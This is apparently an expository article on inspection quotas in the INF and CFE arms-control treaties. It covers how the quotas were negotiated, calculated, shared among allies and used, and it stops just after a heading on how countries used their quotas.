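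Each inspection team carried tape measures, scales, torches, compasses and two Polaroid cameras, along with a radiation detector for special cases. Inspectors could ask for a photograph of anything that did not match the declared data and that the escorts could not explain. The escorts took two photographs, one for each government, and the inspectors recorded the problem in a report that both team leaders signed. Either government could then raise the problem in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that the treaty set up to handle compliance questions.

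Each side could have only one team at a time inspecting a current site and one inspecting a former site. An inspection cancelled because of bad weather or a delay by the host did not count against the inspecting country's quota, so a host could not use up the quota by causing delays.

### Inspections outside the quota

Most inspections in the first three years did not count against the quota. The two countries could conduct more than 340 inspections in the first full year, of which only 40 were quota inspections.

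*Baseline inspections* came first. Each side had 60 days from 1 July 1988 to visit the other's listed missile bases and support facilities, except missile factories, and check the number of missiles there against the declared number. Up to ten of these inspections could run at once.

*Elimination inspections* checked the destruction of the missiles and launchers. Each side had a duty as well as a right to conduct them, since the treaty said that it "shall" do so. Once a country had emptied a base and announced that it was closed, the other side could make a *closeout inspection* within 60 days of the scheduled closing date. According to Harahan, Soviet teams carried out 31 of these at American sites, with seven in the first year, none in the second and 24 in the third. A separate exchange of letters allowed the United States up to six visits to former silos of the SS-4, an older Soviet missile.

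The last kind was *continuous monitoring* at factory gates. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and as many Soviet inspectors beside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the Pershing II. Votkinsk mattered because it assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. All vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave by one gate, where the Americans could weigh and measure them and use imaging equipment to look inside missile canisters. The most intrusive step, having a canister opened, was subject to a quota of eight times a year.

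The treaty also set a quota for satellite observation. The United States could ask the Soviet Union six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base that inspectors could not visit. The Soviet side had six hours to open the roofs and bring the missiles into view, and the roofs had to stay open until 12 hours after the request. This arrangement lasted until a treaty on long-range missiles came into force, or for three years at most.

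The quota inspections therefore filled the gaps between other checks, which followed their own timetable. Harahan reports that early American estimates put the whole effort, including escorting Soviet teams, at up to 400 staff and over $120 million a year.

### How much of the quota each side used

Between June 1988 and June 1991 each country used all 60 of its short-notice inspections, according to Harahan. Since each could make 20 a year and the treaty had no provision for carrying unused visits forward, each must have made 20 in every treaty year. In the first year, both had to wait 90 days before visiting active bases and fit those visits into the remaining time.

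Harahan's history ends in 1991. Meier (2018), in *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty*, reports 851 on-site inspections of all types from 1988 to 2001, 60% of them by the United States. The United States therefore conducted roughly 510 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors roughly 340. The larger American share is consistent with there being more Soviet sites and missiles to check.

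The total of 851 inspections is sometimes the only figure available, but it is a poor measure of how much of the quota the two sides used. Even if both had used every short-notice inspection the quota allowed over 13 years, these would have made up 370 of the 851, or 43%. Because the total is not broken down by type, readers cannot tell from it whether either side left visits unused after 1991.

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 complicated the sharing of inspections. Six of the new states had sites that American teams could inspect. Four of them, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, took an active part in the treaty and agreed on how to divide the inspections of American sites. According to the State Department, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, chose not to take part in inspections.

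### Whether the decline made sense

The quota first fell, from 20 to 15, as soon as the treaty's three-year deadline for destroying the missiles had passed, because the inspectors' job became simpler. Before the deadline, they were checking numbers that kept changing. Greenham Common, an American base in England, still had 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers in the second year. After the deadline, the correct number at every site was zero, so inspectors only had to check that nothing had come back.

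Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, expected this in the first year. After a closeout inspection in Latvia in December 1988, a local reporter asked whether he would return. He said he probably would, but infrequently, because "the missiles are all destroyed and the bases are empty."

The second cut, from 15 to 10 in 1996, did not coincide with any such change, as neither side had a new obligation to meet in the eighth year. The negotiators may have expected confidence to grow, wanted to save money, or settled on a number between two proposals.

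The total amount of inspection fell much faster than the quota. After the last closeout visits ended in the summer of 1991, the two sides together could make 30 short-notice inspections a year, in addition to monitoring at the factory gates, which was less than a tenth of what they could do in the first year.

The decline in the quota is hard to justify by the sampling formula alone. Bases could still be inspected after they closed, so the list of sites hardly shrank. If the Soviet Union had brought missiles back to one of its 130 sites, the chance of a random inspection there within a year would have fallen from 15% under the first quota to 8% under the last. The amount of cheating that mattered had not grown to offset this lower chance. Under a ban, a small hidden force is arguably more serious than the same number of extra missiles in a force of hundreds.

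The better argument for lowering the quota is that a closed base was a poor place to cheat. American inspectors knew its layout, satellites could watch it for new activity, and any banned missile found there would have clearly proved a violation. A government that wanted to hide missiles would probably have put them at an unlisted site. The visits mainly stopped either side from using its old bases to rearm quickly, and occasional, unpredictable visits may have been enough for that.

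This argument is weaker for bases that were converted to a new use. The Soviet Union converted some of its SS-20 bases for the SS-25, which it carried on a mobile launcher in a sealed canister. American negotiators feared that a canister might hide an SS-20. Because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 only one, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister. In 1989 a special American team took reference measurements at one base of each kind. After that, if a reading differed from the reference by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, regardless of the readings.

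A converted base held legal SS-25 missiles that resembled banned ones, so inspections there were just as necessary in 2000 as in 1990. A smaller quota was tolerable because the inspecting side could choose where to use it. American teams could make most of their ten visits to converted bases and few to empty ones, but each extra visit to a converted base left one fewer for everywhere else.

### The end of inspections and the 9M729 dispute

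The right to short-notice inspections and to monitoring at the factory gates ended after 13 years, in 2001. The ban and the duty to exchange updated data every six months had no end date, and the Special Verification Commission remained. Without on-site checks, each side had to rely mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence to detect violations during the treaty's last 18 years.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile to a range the treaty prohibited. According to Meier, Russia at first refused to discuss the charge in detail, saying it did not know which missile the Americans meant. In 2017 reports emerged that Russia had deployed two battalions of the missile, and an American official eventually identified it by its Russian name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it complied with the treaty,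 so the dispute turned to how far it could fly.

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian non-compliance as a key reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

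If the quota had continued at ten visits a year, American inspectors could still have gone only to current and former sites on the treaty's lists, which the two sides drew up in 1987 and 1988 for missiles they were about to destroy. Russia had no reason to keep a new missile at any of them. The treaty also exempted certain research and development launch sites from inspection. During the dispute over the 9M729, inspectors could have visited many empty bases and reported on them accurately without finding any evidence about that missile.

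Even if inspectors had reached the missile, they could not have determined its range. The treaty defined the range of a new cruise missile as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. Inspectors had tape measures and scales, and the rules let them examine a missile only from the outside. They might have estimated how much fuel it could hold from its dimensions, but they could not have learned how efficiently the engine burned fuel or how far Russia had flown the missile in tests. The neutron detector would not have helped because it distinguished missiles by their warheads. In the SS-25 case, by contrast, the two sides had agreed in advance on a visible or measurable difference between the legal missile and the banned one.

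The same problem affected Russia's main countercharge, that launchers at an American missile defence base in Deveselu, Romania, could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the software and control systems to do so. Romania was never a basing country under the treaty, so Russian inspectors would have had no right to visit the base even if the quota had continued. They would also have learned little about the software from a visit with the old equipment.

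Continued inspections could still have helped in a smaller way. If a 9M729 had appeared at a listed site, the inspectors could have asked for a photograph, and both governments would have had an agreed picture of the disputed missile. Russia would then have found it difficult to say that it did not know which missile the United States meant. Regular visits might also have kept experienced inspectors and escorts in contact. The Special Verification Commission met only twice over the dispute, in 2016 and 2017, apparently without result.

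In 1987 the negotiators discussed a right to inspect suspect sites, which would have come closer to solving the problem because it might have brought inspectors to the missile. To settle the dispute, the inspectors would also have needed a way to establish the missile's range, such as test records or a demonstration that both sides accepted as representative. While the treaty was still in force, Meier proposed that Russia demonstrate that the 9M729 could not fly more than 500 km and that the two sides inspect each other's disputed systems.

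## The CFE Treaty's percentage quotas: how they were negotiated and calculated

In the INF Treaty's first three years, its flat quota let inspectors visit about 15% of Soviet sites a year and 65% of American ones. A flat quota would have worked even less well for the CFE Treaty of 1990 on conventional weapons in Europe. Its 22 signatories ranged from the Soviet Union, with 910 objects of verification, to Luxembourg, with two, and Iceland, with none. Twenty inspections a year for each country would have covered about 2% of the Soviet objects and allowed ten visits to each of Luxembourg's. The negotiators chose a percentage instead, which required them to agree first on what to count.

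### Two formulas for the quota

The talks opened in Vienna in March 1989 and covered the land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, more than 6 million square kilometres. Earlier talks on cutting troops in central Europe had just ended after 16 years without a result. According to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate committee's report on the CFE Treaty, the main obstacle was a disagreement over how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there. In 1985 the West offered to set that dispute aside in return for intensive monitoring, but the Pact considered the inspections excessive for the small cuts proposed.

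By March 1989 the Soviet position had changed. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said there was "no verification measure which we would not be ready to consider", as long as it was reciprocal. The two sides still had to agree on how much inspection to allow.

NATO's proposal of September 1989 measured the quota in days of inspectors' presence. The number of days was to "reflect relevant parameters", according to *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study for the US Department of Energy (Houser 1990). *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, by two SIPRI researchers, lists those parameters as a country's area and the number of treaty-limited weapons there (Koulik and Kokoski 1991). The Warsaw Pact wanted to base the quota on the number of military units, storage sites and training camps.

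Each formula suited the side that proposed it. The Soviet Union had the largest territory in the zone and a huge advantage in conventional weapons, so NATO's formula would have sent most of the inspectors east. Eastern delegates complained that it would give the West 900 inspection days a year and the East only 400. Independent estimates at the time were about 800 inspections a year in Warsaw Pact countries and 350 in NATO countries.

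NATO officials replied that counting units would distort the quotas, because some countries spread small arsenals over many sites and others kept large arsenals at a few. They had a point. Suppose two countries each hide 100 extra tanks. One puts them in two large depots, and the other has to divide them among 20 small garrisons. If inspectors visit a random 15% of the objects in each country, they have about a 28% chance of reaching at least one of the two depots and a 96% chance of reaching at least one of the 20 garrisons. Inspecting the same percentage of objects in each country therefore doesn't give inspectors the same chance of catching the same amount of cheating.

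Soviet military officials also objected to the number of inspections. They calculated that NATO intended to have an average of five teams at work each day during the first 120 days, and that each team could inspect two or three objects a day. That comes to between 1,200 and 1,800 inspections in the Soviet Union, enough to inspect all 910 objects the country declared in February 1991 and some of them twice.

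### How the two sides reached a number

Oleg Grinevsky, the head of the Soviet delegation, said Soviet experts thought quotas covering 7–8% of the objects were enough, but he offered more to meet NATO's concerns.

| Period | Soviet offer in 1990 | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the opening figures | Up to 15% | 20% |
| While countries cut their weapons | 10% | 10% a year |
| Check of the reduced levels | 15% | 20% |
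| Every year afterwards | Up to 10% | 15% |

The Soviet offer was close to the view of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, which considered a 10% check each year sufficient.

The final treaty used the Warsaw Pact's counting method, with percentages that matched the Soviet offer in one period and exceeded it by five percentage points in the other three. Judging from the result, this looks like a trade, and if it was, NATO gave up more. Under the treaty, 15% of the 1,507 objects that the Soviet Union and its former allies declared in February 1991 came to about 226 inspections a year, compared with the estimated 800 under NATO's formula. Koulik and Kokoski also judged the final quotas closer to the Soviet proposals.

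By then NATO had already reduced its own demands. The United States had wanted to post inspectors at hundreds of weapons factories in both alliances and at checkpoints where equipment entered or left the treaty zone, but it dropped the plan in January 1990 after several allies objected. Jonathan Dean, a former American ambassador, criticised NATO for opposing permanent observers at major headquarters and airfields. Jennone Walker, who had represented the State Department at the talks, replied that such observers would have been useful, but that almost nobody in the American government thought them necessary for detecting militarily significant cheating.

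The Warsaw Pact also made proposals that did not make it into the treaty. Houser lists inspection posts at railway junctions, ports and air bases, and a right, subject to a quota, to have aircraft rolled out of their hangars for satellites to see. The second resembles the INF rule on opening the garage roofs at SS-25 bases. In July 1990, Houser assumed for planning purposes that neither alliance would accept a costly system or a long-term foreign presence, and that NATO especially wanted the least intrusive system. Each side had to accept the inspections it demanded of the other, so NATO had to weigh its interest in seeing Soviet bases against its wish to limit visits to its own.

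Politics also reduced the demand for inspections. Koulik and Kokoski attribute the more modest system to increased trust as the Cold War ended, the cost of a stricter system, and the practical impossibility of tracking every weapon.

### Four policy choices behind a quota

While the talks were still under way, Strait and Sicherman (2008), in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, studied how many inspections NATO needed in order to check the Warsaw Pact's opening figures. (The date comes from a library record; the text describes the treaty as still to come.) They used decision analysis, a method that compares options by the probability and value of their possible outcomes. They found that the number of inspections depends on four policy decisions:

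- the desired probability of detecting a violation, and of falsely accusing the other side;
- the trade-off between better verification and the intrusiveness of extra inspections;
- the size of force that would count as a militarily significant violation;
- how far a country coordinates with its allies and relies on their inspections.

A simpler version of the earlier sampling formula, which Koulik and Kokoski use, helps show how much these choices matter. If a share p of the objects hold excess equipment and inspectors make n random visits, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This version assumes inspectors may visit the same object twice, so it slightly understates the chance if they never do. Solving for n gives the number of inspections required for a given chance of detection.

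| Share of objects with excess equipment | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 |

The definition of a significant violation has by far the largest effect on the number of inspections needed. Raising the desired chance of detection from 90% to 95% adds about 30% to the number. A government that worries only about violations at 10% of the objects, instead of 1%, needs less than a tenth as many inspections.

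The 1% case is less alarming than it sounds if the aim of cheating is a large hidden force. A country that exceeded its equipment limit by 10% and hid the excess at only 1% of its objects would have to store about 11 times the normal amount at each of them, which satellites might well notice. A smaller excess at the same few places would be much easier to hide, so it matters a great deal how large an excess counts as significant.

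Coordination among allies also greatly improves the chance of finding a violation. In the 1% case, 300 shared inspections give a 95% chance, while a government that trusts only its own 50 inspections has a 39% chance.

One reason not to simply add more visits is that each one risks a false accusation. Inspectors might wrongly conclude that a unit has too many tanks, perhaps because some are there for repair. If the chance of this were 2% per visit, a made-up figure, 300 visits would produce an average of six false alarms. Inspectors could avoid these by ignoring small discrepancies, but they would then miss small violations.

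Governments have to make these decisions themselves, and reasonable governments could choose values that imply anything from a few dozen inspections to several hundred. The negotiators settled on 20% for the first 120 days, which gave about 301 inspections of the eastern countries' objects, using the February 1991 list. That is almost exactly the number required for a 95% chance in the 1% case, though there is no evidence that the negotiators chose 20% for this reason.

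### What counts as one object

Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, a military unit counted as an object of verification if it held equipment that the treaty limited and was one of the following:

- a brigade or regiment, or an air force wing or air regiment;
- an independent battalion or squadron;
- a battalion or squadron that belonged to a larger unit but had a separate location.

Storage sites, independent repair units, training establishments and military airfields also counted as objects of verification if treaty-limited equipment was permanently or routinely present. An airfield needed at least six combat aircraft or helicopters operating there routinely. A training establishment needed at least 30 treaty-limited items, or more than 12 of one kind. An airfield or training establishment did not count separately if it already contained another object of verification.

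A base with three tank regiments and an independent repair unit counts as four objects. Inspectors who choose the first regiment can look at its buildings and the base's common areas, but they need another inspection to look at the second regiment. Soviet officials explained the rule to the United States in these terms in autumn 1990. Seeing the whole base takes four inspections.

Suppose a country has 400 objects at 200 sites. A quota of 15% of its sites would allow 30 visits a year, each covering a whole base, while a quota of 15% of its objects would allow 60 visits, each covering one object. If visits were chosen at random, inspectors would see about 15% of the objects under either rule. But under the first rule, they would probably choose the largest bases and see much more than 15%. The government could spread its units over more bases, which would raise its quota, or move them all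 onto a few bases, which would lower it. Counting objects removes most of the incentive for inspectors to favor large bases and for governments to rearrange their units.

The quota fixed the number of visits, but the value of each visit also depended on the site's boundaries. The Protocol counted associated firing ranges, training areas, maintenance and storage areas, and railway loading facilities as part of the site if the relevant equipment was regularly there. During the first inspections, team chief Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz argued with the Russian side over its interpretation of a declared site. According to *Declared Site Access*, he said the Russian interpretation did not follow the specific definition in the negotiating history, and he reminded his counterpart that the inspectors write the reports. A team chief could record such a dispute as an ambiguity, but doing so did not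 give inspectors access to the disputed area.

### The percentages in each period

The table applies the treaty's percentages to a country that has 400 objects throughout and no foreign forces on its territory.

| Period | Rate | Inspections it must accept | Of these, challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days after entry into force | 20% | 80 | Up to 12 |
| Next three years | 10% a year | 40 a year | Up to 6 a year |
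| Next 120 days | 20% | 80 | Up to 12 |
| Every year afterwards | 15% a year | 60 a year | Up to 13 a year |

The 20% rate applies to only 120 days. If inspectors kept up that pace for a full year, they would cover about 61% of the objects.

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains the changes. In the first 120 days, inspectors needed to check the figures every country had to provide 30 days after the treaty entered into force. After the three-year reduction period, they needed to check whether countries had made the required cuts and were within their limits.

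The rate was lowest during the three years of reductions because inspectors could also watch countries destroy or convert their surplus weapons. These *reduction inspections* had no quota, and countries could not refuse them. The same was true of inspections that certified changes to certain helicopters and training aircraft. A country with a great deal to destroy might therefore receive many more than 40 visits a year. Reduction sites counted as objects of verification, but the Protocol excluded them from the quota calculation, so opening more of them did not entitle inspectors to visit more regiments.

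The CFE rate rose from 10% to 15% once the reductions were over and inspectors had confirmed the new levels, whereas the INF quota fell after the missiles were gone. Any INF missile was a violation after 1991, but CFE inspectors still had to count thousands of legal tanks and check that no more had arrived. The CFE quota also had no end date. At 15% a year, inspectors would visit an average object about once every seven years.

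Over the first three years and eight months, the country in the table would have to accept 280 inspections within the quota, equal to 70% of its list. This total would normally change as the country disbanded units, because the percentage applied to the latest declared number.

### How challenge inspections used up the quota

A country had to accept challenge inspections numbering up to 15% of its declared-site inspections in the first three periods and up to 23% afterwards. For the country with 400 objects, 23% of its 60 declared-site inspections is 13.8, so it could limit challenge inspections to 13.

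Each challenge also used up a declared-site inspection, so the 13 challenges were part of the 60 inspections. If inspectors used all 13 challenges, they had 47 inspections left for declared sites. If the two quotas had been separate, the total would have been 73.

Many experts had proposed an unlimited right to challenge inspections, but the negotiators preferred a quota. Koulik and Kokoski acknowledge that a limit makes undetected cheating more likely, but they consider the risk of large-scale undetected cheating low, given the treaty's other checks. Their conclusion depends heavily on satellites and other intelligence, because inspectors with only 13 visits a year can't search a large country for a hidden tank depot without information about where to look.

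The rule worked differently for a country with many foreign troops. Its challenge quota depended on all the objects on its territory, including those of foreign forces, but each challenge reduced the host's own declared-site quota by one. Suppose a host has 100 objects and foreign forces have another 300 there. In the last period, the declared-site inspections on its territory come to 60, so it must accept up to 13 challenges. Its own declared-site quota is 15. If inspectors make all 13 challenges, they have two inspections left for the host's own regiments, while the quotas for the foreign forces do not change.

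Germany, or at least its allies, had this problem in mind shortly before the treaty was signed. Negotiators had expected each challenge inspection to cover up to 100 square kilometres, but an area that size in Germany could include several countries' facilities, and inspecting them might have used up too much of Germany's quota. The final limit was 65 square kilometres.

### Other limits on inspections

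Every country had to accept at least one inspection of its objects a year, and every country with territory in the zone had to accept at least one challenge inspection. Luxembourg had two objects, and 15% of two is 0.3, so without the minimum it might never have been inspected. Iceland declared no objects for routine inspection, but it still had to accept one challenge inspection a year. The United States and Canada had forces in Europe but no territory in the zone, so inspectors could visit their units in Europe but could not make challenge inspections in North America.

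In the example with 60 inspections, any one country could carry out at most 30, or half the quota. A similar rule protected foreign forces. If a quarter of the objects in a host country belonged to one foreign army, at most a quarter of the declared-site inspections there could be of that army's sites. Soviet inspectors could not, for example, spend all their visits to Germany on American bases.

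The Protocol also limited how many inspection teams could work in a country at once. The limit was two teams or 2% of the number of objects due for inspection in that period, whichever was greater. The country with 400 objects had 80 due in its busiest period, and 2% of 80 is 1.6, so its limit was always two teams. A country had to accept a third team only if it had at least 150 inspections due in a period.

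Each team had 48 hours for its first inspection and 36 hours for each one after that, up to a total of ten days. The time ran from the team's arrival at the point of entry until its return there. A team that made three inspections therefore had 120 hours (48 + 36 + 36). A team could make at most six inspections with the full time for each, which came to 228 hours, or nine and a half days. If the journey between two sites took more than nine hours, the extra time did not count.

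These allowances were enough to use the whole quota. With two teams always in the country, inspectors have 240 team-days in the first 120 days, and 80 separate 48-hour trips would take 160 of them. The Soviet Union's 182 inspections in the same period would have been harder to fit in, because separate trips would have taken 364 team-days and the limit of three teams allowed only 360. Inspectors would have had to visit several objects on some trips. If each team had inspected six objects per trip, the total would have dropped to about 290 team-days. Inspectors would also have had to spread their trips across the country, since no more than two teams could work in the same Soviet military district at once.

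### The quotas from the 1991 declarations

Koulik and Kokoski list the number of objects each country declared in February 1991. The figures in the table are these numbers multiplied by the treaty's percentages, with fractions dropped because the section of the *Protocol on Inspection* that sets the quotas has no rounding rule. The last column is based on the assumption that the lists stayed the same.

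| Country | Objects | First 120 days | Each year of reductions | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 910 | 182 | 91 | 136 |
| Germany | 470 | 94 | 47 | 70 |
| France | 236 | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 45 | 22 | 33 |
| Italy | 190 | 38 | 19 | 28 |
| Czechoslovakia | 185 | 37 | 18 | 27 |
| United States | 169 | 33 | 16 | 25 |
| Poland | 134 | 26 | 13 | 20 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
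| All 16 NATO members | 1,899 | About 380 | About 190 | About 285 |
| All six former Warsaw Pact members | 1,507 | About 301 | About 151 | About 226 |

NATO had worried about a formula based on units, and it ended up with about 26% more objects than the eastern countries, so it had to accept more inspections. This was partly because German unification in October 1990 moved the East German bases to NATO's list. The eastern countries received 44% of the inspections under the treaty, whereas they would have received about 70% under NATO's own formula.

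The table also shows how much the chance of detection depended on the number of objects in a country. Suppose 1% of a country's objects hold excess equipment. In the last period, a country with 400 objects has four such places, and 60 random inspections have about a 48% chance of reaching at least one in a year. In the Soviet Union, with nine such places, 136 inspections have about a 77% chance, because inspectors visit almost the same percentage of objects but have more violations to find.

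### Merging units and moving them off the list

A country's quota depended on how many objects it declared, so it could reduce the number of inspections by declaring fewer. The Protocol allowed several ways to do this without hiding anything.

The simplest was to combine battalions. A battalion with a separate location normally counted as an object. But if it was within 15 kilometres of its brigade's headquarters or of another battalion in the same brigade, the country could treat it as part of the brigade, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Suppose 100 of the 400 objects in the earlier example are battalions of this kind. Combining them with their brigades would cut the government's list to 300 objects and its yearly quota from 60 to 45, without moving any tanks.

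A visit to a brigade now includes its nearby battalions, so 45 inspections may cover about the same share of the country's equipment as 60 did before. But a team of nine has a larger area to inspect in the same amount of time. The government benefits mainly from having fewer visits to host.

The exact definitions left smaller gaps. A training school with 12 tanks and 12 artillery pieces fell below both thresholds, so it did not count as an object. The American analysis describes a division with one regiment and several separate companies that hold equipment limited by the treaty. Only the regiment counted as an object, and inspectors could visit a company under the routine quota only if it shared a site with an object.

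Transferring a unit to a different service had a more serious effect. Naval infantry, coastal defence and internal security forces did not count as objects of verification. According to the American analysis, naval infantry tanks still counted towards a country's limits, but inspectors could reach them only through challenge inspections, which the host could refuse. If a government transferred 40 of its 400 units to the naval infantry, its quota would fall only from 60 to 54. But those 40 units would no longer be open to routine inspection, so a government that wanted to keep extra tanks could put them there.

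This problem arose as soon as the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union handed over a list with about a third fewer objects than its negotiators had indicated, which meant about a third fewer inspections under every percentage quota. In the months before signature, it had moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty zone, which was legal because the treaty did not yet apply. It had also reassigned some army units to naval infantry and coastal defence, and it argued that the treaty did not cover them. Other countries feared that it was evading the limits as well as the inspections, and the dispute delayed ratification while they spent seven months negotiating a solution.

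## Sharing out and using up quotas in Europe, 1990 to the present

The dispute over the Soviet list delayed the CFE Treaty's provisional entry into force until 17 July 1992. By then the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed, but the treaty still divided its members into a western and an eastern group.

The treaty's percentages fixed how many inspections each country had to accept, its passive quota, but not who would carry them out. NATO's members had agreed not to inspect one another, so all their inspections went to the eastern group. Each group divided the other's combined passive quotas among its own members. The *Protocol on Inspection* left this division entirely to each group, but every country had to tell all the others its active quota, the number of inspections it could carry out, normally by 15 January.

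### How NATO divided its inspections

NATO had prepared for this by setting up a Verification Coordinating Committee in mid-1990, about six months before the signing. Each of the 16 allies sent two representatives. The committee usually met monthly and made all its decisions by consensus, according to a history of the American inspectors' work that the Federation of American Scientists has put online. A small professional staff prepared the schedules and managed the data.

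The committee started from a simple proportion. If an ally has to accept p inspections, NATO as a whole P, and the eastern group E, the ally's starting figure is

(p / P) × E.

During the baseline period, the first 120 days, NATO had 251 inspections to conduct. Dividing them in proportion to passive quotas would have given the United States, which had 8% of NATO's total, about 20. After a heated debate it received 45, or 18%, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That left 206 for the other 15 allies, about 25 fewer than under a proportional split.

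Under the formula, a country gets more inspections if it opens more of its own bases to inspection. American officials argued that this was a poor measure of what the United States contributed to the alliance. They added that the United States had experience from earlier treaties, and the money and transport to carry out many visits. European governments replied that European security was their business too and they wanted their share. Some smaller allies had few objects of verification and only a handful of treaty specialists. They gave inspections to the United States on condition that their own inspectors could join the American teams.

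The result affected staffing as well as prestige. American planners had expected to carry out 20% to 50% of NATO's baseline visits, or about 60 to 150 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The shorter Soviet list and the smaller American share reduced this to about 45. The American agency cut its planned inspection teams from 16 to eight, and Colonel Lawrence Kelley, its chief of operations in Europe, complained that this left no reserve if anything went wrong.

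### Fitting 251 visits into 120 days

The allies also had to coordinate the timing of their inspections, because a country normally had to accept only two teams at a time. If they had planned separately, too many teams might have arrived at once and lost visits.

In December 1990 the committee considered a grid designed by Colonel John Reppert of the American agency, and adopted the idea after long discussions. The grid listed the eastern countries along one side, with the Soviet Union broken down by military district, and three-day blocks along the other. Each ally signed up for a country and a block, the staff compared the requests, and the allies negotiated over any clashes. The 120 days contained 40 blocks, so the allies had to average just over six inspections per block to use all 251.

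Most allies wanted to inspect Russia, somewhat fewer wanted to inspect Ukraine, and there was much less interest in the other countries. With two teams in Russia during every block, the grid would have had room for 80 team visits there, or five for each ally. The committee gave every ally at least some chance to inspect the countries that mattered most to it. Each ally then decided for itself which regiment or depot to inspect, so the shared schedule did not list the specific sites.

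Eastern escorts disliked American teams arriving late at night or at weekends, and some would happily have let an inspection wait until morning. The escorts did not know that NATO had a full schedule of three-day blocks. A delay of a few hours could have stopped another allied team from carrying out its own visit, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The committee also organised reduction inspections, which had no quota. In August 1992 a team of five Americans, an Italian, a Belgian, a Canadian and a Briton visited a repair plant at Wünsdorf in Germany. They recorded the serial numbers of 100 armoured vehicles due for reduction over the next 30 days and watched workers destroy two of them. The committee kept the numbers for a second team, led by a different country, which returned to confirm what had happened to the other 98.

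Reduction inspections had no quota, but cost limited them. Many allies declined to lead them because the leading country had to arrange transport, beds and meals. The United States led five of NATO's 23 in the baseline period. Eastern countries at first reduced their weapons in small batches over 30 days, which meant more trips for the inspectors. An American commander, Colonel William Smith, suggested larger batches spread over the 90 days that the rules allowed.

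### Visits from the same group

NATO's members chose not to inspect one another, although the treaty allowed a country to inspect a member of its own group up to five times a year. Each visit used up one inspection from the host's passive quota.

A government with something to hide could therefore have invited friendly countries to use up its quota. The treaty's other limit would not have prevented this. A host did not have to let any one country take more than half of its quota, but it could choose to. The host could not waive the five-visit limit, however, because that applied to the country making the visits.

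How well the limit worked depended on the size of the host's quota. The table uses the yearly quotas for the period after the reductions, based on the February 1991 lists. It assumes that the other five members of the original eastern group make as many friendly visits as the rule allows.

| Host | Yearly quota | Friendly visits possible | Share of quota used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 136 | 25 | 18% |
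| Czechoslovakia | 27 | 25 | 93% |
| Poland | 20 | 20 | 100% |

NATO could always have inspected most of its share of Soviet bases, but four countries friendly to Poland could have kept it out of Poland for a year by using up Poland's inspection quota. The problem grew when new states replaced the Soviet Union. With 14 members in the eastern group, one country could receive up to 65 inspections a year from the other members.

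The records are too incomplete to show whether any government used the rule this way. No complete list of inspections exists for the period before June 1994, and nobody kept a central record of the visits that eastern countries made to each other, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The available numbers make large-scale shielding unlikely in the baseline period. The 1991 lists implied about 301 inspections of eastern countries, and NATO had 251 to carry out. Changes to the lists or visits within the eastern group might explain the gap of about 50. Even if all 50 were visits within the eastern group, NATO would still have had five-sixths of the total. A small country could still have shielded itself without changing these figures much.

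After Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, the rule limiting inspections between allies also limited Russia's access to NATO territory. The treaty's western group never included the new allies, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022) notes. Legally, they were still in the same group as Russia. Under the text of the Protocol, Russia could make no more than five inspections a year in Poland, while it could take up to half the quota of Germany or Italy.

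### Guests and shared reports

The two groups began to mix well before then. In January 1993 NATO invited the eastern countries to send inspectors as guests on its teams. The inspecting country led the team, and guests from several others could take part. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 83 of these mixed teams worked in eastern Europe from 1993 to June 1994. Germany opened more than half of its inspections to guests. General Heinz Loquai, who directed the German verification centre, said that the inspected countries, especially former Warsaw Pact members, did not at first find it easy to understand why the guests were there.

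Eastern governments soon returned the invitation, and in June 1994 NATO's committee confirmed that western inspectors could join eastern teams inspecting other eastern countries. American, French, Dutch and Belgian inspectors took part in many of these visits over the next two years. A friendly inspection is much less useful for avoiding outside scrutiny when a western inspector is on the team.

Guest inspectors could see a foreign base without using any of their own country's inspections. For a government with a small active quota or travel budget, this was the least demanding way to see more. Even the United States relied on it heavily. Between July 1992 and March 1996, American inspectors led 274 inspections of all kinds and joined another 290 led by other countries.

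Governments also pooled their findings. NATO kept a database called VERITY, which held information from inspection reports and its members' yearly figures on their forces. In November 1993 NATO offered access to the 14 eastern countries, and all except Armenia and Azerbaijan accepted. The expanded system began operating in March 1994 and tracked the data that countries exchanged, the weapons they destroyed, and the time and place of each inspection.

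If 1% of the eastern objects held excess equipment in 1992, the 45 American baseline visits alone had about a 36% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with about 92% for all 251 allied visits. The allies had to trust each other's reports to benefit from the larger number. VERITY had no legal status, and a government could not be sure that a foreign team had looked as carefully as its own would have.

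### How countries used their quotas

The most detailed figures are American, because the US inspection agency counted its own visits every year.

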